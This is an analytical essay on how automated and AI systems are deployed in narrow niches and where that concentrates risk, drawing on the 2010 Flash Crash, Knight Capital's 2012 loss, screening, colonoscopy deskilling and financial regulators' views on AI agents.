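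The new results also leave out work that nobody has measured. A freelance project arrives with a description of what the client wants, so somebody has already decided what to order. If an agent succeeds on 41% of projects but can't tell which ones, the client has to check them all, as revisers had to check every sentence from TAUM-AVIATION. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers still direct and review Claude's work, so Claude is largely an assistive system by the definitions used here. That may not be true for much longer. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and it is hard to believe that people read all of it carefully.

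General-purpose AI removes one reason for narrow niches, the cost of building a separate system for each task, but it does not remove the need for permission or determine who pays for mistakes. AI is most likely to spread beyond narrow niches in work that needs no licence and where errors are easy to find and fix, which includes much of programming and freelance design. Machine translation already spread this way across nearly all subjects once general systems were good enough. In medicine and transport, regulators can still restrict a system to a few uses even if it is capable of many more.

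Regulators can also shrink a technology's niche. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Its cars kept running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week. California imposed the ban even though, by Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, the cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

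A forecast should therefore allow for permission to be withdrawn. In the mammography example, if one in ten of the remaining programmes that had given permission withdrew it each year and no others joined, 59% would be left after five years. The share of mammograms that no person reads would fall from 7.5% to 4.4%, even if the software got no worse.

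## Where narrow deployment concentrates risk

Knowing that no person reads 4.4% of mammograms does not tell anyone how much harm could follow. That depends on risk exposure, which for a single niche is

cases handled × share not reviewed × failure rate × loss per failure.

The table applies this to a year of two invented uses of AI.

| Use | Cases | Share not reviewed | Failure rate | Loss per failure | Risk exposure |
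|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting business letters | 10 million | 5% | 1 in 100 | 20 euros | 100,000 euros |
| Clearing screening scans | 3 million | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 euros | 7.5 million euros |

People review about 85% of all these cases. Scans account for three-quarters of the unreviewed cases and almost 99% of the risk exposure. If offices drafted twice as many letters with AI, average adoption would rise a great deal, but risk exposure would hardly change.

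English cervical screening is an example of unsupervised decisions concentrated in a few places, because eight laboratories handle millions of samples a year and may let machines report negative HPV results without human review. A survey asking every English laboratory whether it used autonomous machines would count at most eight that used them for cervical screening.

The formula omits the harm from cases that people do review, such as cancers that readers overlook because the software did not mark them. It also gives only an average, which may not show how many failures happen at once.

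### One fault in many cases

Suppose, again with invented figures, that one system clears 125,000 scans a month on its own and that a fault adds one miss per 2,500 scans. The fault causes 50 extra misses a month. A radiologist with the same fault who read 5,000 scans a year would add two misses a year.

The system does the work of 300 such radiologists. Suppose the system and each radiologist have a 1% chance of having the fault in any year, and the fault lasts all year. Both arrangements then average six extra misses a year. Among the 300 radiologists, about three have the fault in a typical year, and ten or more have it only about once in a thousand years, so the yearly total almost never reaches 20. The system causes no extra misses in 99 years out of 100 and 600 in the remaining year. Real radiologists' faults are less independent, since those who trained together may share a blind spot,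 but radiologists do not all change overnight, as the system can after a software update.

Concentration also makes a fault easier to find. If the system clears half of a programme's scans, and six women in every 1,000 have cancer, the programme finds about 1,500 cancers a month. A shortfall of 50 in one month could easily be chance, but a shortfall of 150 over three months probably would not be. The radiologist finds about 30 cancers a year, so nobody would notice two fewer. Engineers can also repair the software everywhere at once. But a programme has to pool the figures from all its sites to see the shortfall. Vara's system monitors each site separately, and no single site has enough cancers to reveal it.

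### The crash of 6 May 2010

Securities trading has the best-documented failures of this kind. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-minis are electronically traded futures on the S&P 500 index. The company used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

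High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, were among the first buyers, but they soon began selling too. During the crash, trading volume per minute averaged nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. The mutual fund's program therefore sold faster, even though buyers were becoming scarce.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

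Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Kirilenko and colleagues examined four days of account-level records of E-mini trades. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at the best price before slower traders could. They recommended more short pauses like the one that ended the fall.

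Nobody found a malfunction in the selling program. It followed its instructions, so its failure rate per order would have been close to zero. The harm came from how the programs reacted to one another, which the risk exposure formula misses because it counts failures case by case.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a mistake on one server affected its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router handled only about 1% of American share trading.

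According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code in the router. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already traded, and did not retest Power Peg. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending orders forever. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied this code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

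When the market opened, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg on the eighth server. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Knight lost roughly $2.2 million for each of the 212 orders.

Knight could have caught the mistake earlier. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error to staff, who did not usually read such messages. After the market opened, senior staff saw unwanted shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could stop the orders. It also had no procedure for shutting down the router. While the router was running, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, and those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

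People were therefore watching the system and had the power to intervene, but did not know what was wrong or how to stop it. If losses had built up evenly, automatically stopping the router after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million.

### Controls on trading

After the 2010 crash, American exchanges introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved sharply. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades outside a price band, according to Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers*. The SEC also tightened the rules for halting the whole market, because the old ones had not stopped trading during the crash. The new thresholds are falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, instead of 10%, 20% and 30%, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

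Knight's loss came two months later, before the new price bands took effect. The bands could have caught only part of the problem, since just 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10%. Stopping the rest would have required a limit on Knight's own orders. The SEC had required brokers to have such limits since 2011, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, believing that the firm complied.

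### AI agents in finance

Financial regulators now worry that AI agents could cause similar crashes. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that systemically important parts of finance still made limited use of agents. But the committee warned that many agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments too quickly for banks and regulators to react, even if each agent worked as intended.

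Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the same concern about bank deposits that month. He also warned about traders relying on a few AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Such models could make different firms behave like a single large trader.

The Bank of England and another British regulator asked financial firms about their use of agents in a survey published in October. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still made, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, which vary greatly in size. Knight alone accounted for about a tenth of American share trading in 2012, so one firm that large among the 2% could make more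 unsupervised decisions than all the others combined.

The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets, in a project called Logos, because testing agents one at a time would not show how they react to each other. The Bank of England has also considered "kill switches" for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

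Britain has been slower to deal with shared suppliers. The government can put technology companies under regulators' supervision if many financial firms depend on them. In April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A minister replied that the government expected to name the first companies that year.

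### Insurers' exclusions

An insurer can cover 300 radiologists cheaply because they rarely all make the same mistake in the same year. It cannot spread the risk of a single program this way, even if the program causes no more harm on average. Some American malpractice insurers therefore refuse to cover autonomous software. Works in Progress quotes typical contract wording: "Coverage applies solely to interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". The insurer Berkley calls its version an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

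These exclusions reduce risk by discouraging hospitals from letting software work alone. But they give a hospital a reason to have a doctor sign each report after barely looking at it. The hospital's records would then show that a person had reviewed every case, even though the software had in effect worked alone.

A hospital that goes ahead without insurance may have trouble recovering its losses from the vendor. Rishi Seth, a radiologist at the radiology software company Rad AI, writes that vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnoses (*Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*). He fears that hospitals, doctors and vendors would blame one another. The maker of IDx-DR, however, accepts liability for errors when a clinic uses the product as its label directs.

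### Loss of skill

If the people who handle an autonomous system's harder cases get worse at the task, the system becomes riskier even though the software has not changed.

The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using software to spot adenomas in late 2021, on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

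Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on the software may partly explain it. But the doctors were also much busier, because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which could greatly affect how many they found.

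The results with the software switched on also raise doubts that lost skill was the only problem. Doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. One would expect the software to make up for much of any lost skill, whereas a change in patients or workload would have lowered the rate both with and without it.

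A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software, and counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
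|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. The trial was better designed than the Polish study because the researchers planned it in advance, but it was not randomised, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The result makes a large, rapid loss of skill less likely but does not rule out a small one.

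Neither study tested what happens when software takes over all the routine cases, since a doctor still performed every colonoscopy. A radiologist whose software clears the normal scans gets much less practice at recognising them, and a trainee may never get enough. A practical form of this dependence has already appeared in cervical screening, where William Tench's laboratory was prepared to stop reading smears if it lost its machine.

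### Misuse

Approval, liability and customers' trust keep legitimate use narrow, but they do not restrain people who use AI for fraud or cyberattacks. Criminals also lose less from errors. In the threshold calculation, a clinic had to stop clearing scans once the chance of an extra miss reached 2 in 10,000. A fraudster who sends a million messages can profit even if nearly all of them fail, because a failed message costs almost nothing and the victims bear the losses from the successful ones.

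Slow adoption by hospitals and banks is therefore weak evidence that the risk of misuse is low. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is too weak to be dangerous in some field. Slow adoption is 90% likely if AI is too weak, and still 70% likely if it is capable, because approval and liability hold back legitimate users anyway. On these invented figures, slow adoption should raise the forecaster's estimate from 50% to only 56%. In a field without such barriers, slow adoption might be only 20% likely if AI were capable, and the same observation would raise the estimate from 50% to 82%. Slow adoption among freelance designers would thus be more informative than slow adoption among radiologists.

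In July 2026, the Bank of England warned that rapid advances in AI had increased concerns about cyberattacks, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). In September, its governor, Andrew Bailey, warned that AI models were getting better at exploiting vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. Four months after the July warning, however, the Bank's committee described the use of agents in important financial functions as limited.

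Misusers also face barriers, because they have to get access to a capable model, avoid the police and turn a successful attack into money. Defenders such as banks can use AI to search their own software for weaknesses before a thief does, and one repair can protect all of a bank's customers. But the bank must test the repair before installing it, because a careless update can cause a loss like Knight's. In the meantime, an attacker may need only one weakness that the bank has not yet repaired.

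Slow adoption also gives people time to learn. Regulators can study simulated markets and design kill switches while few agents trade with broad autonomy. This argument works well for accidents, because they become more common as legitimate use grows. It is weaker for misuse, since delaying legitimate use does not delay criminals and may delay defenders.

Even for accidents, extra time helps only if people learn the right lesson. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used leftover test data when the market opened. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

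### What to track in each niche

An economy-wide adoption rate would have missed most of these dangers. Five measurements for each niche would be more useful:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Cases the machine decides each month, and the most it could decide in an hour | Knight's router turned 212 orders into 4 million trades |
| Review rate | Share of cases a person examines before the output takes effect, with the time spent on each | A signature alone does not show that anyone looked |
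| Shared suppliers | Share of cases across all organisations that depend on the same model, data or cloud company | Separate firms can fail together |
| Fallback capacity | Cases that trained people could take over within a week | Staff numbers and skills may shrink while the machine works well |
| Speed of reversal | Time from the first warning to the last faulty output | Knight took more than two hours, counting from its first email |

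The risk from shared suppliers is the hardest to measure from inside one organisation. A hospital knows which program it uses, but only the vendor or a regulator can count all the hospitals that use it.

How quickly an organisation can stop using an automated system often depends on its capacity to do the work without it. A trading firm can switch off a faulty program and stop trading for the day, but a screening programme still has to read its scans. If two radiologists normally read each mammogram and software clears half the mammograms without them, the programme needs only half as many human readings. If it has also cut its radiologists by half, switching off the software would double the work of those who remain, so managers would be tempted to keep running software they no longer trusted.
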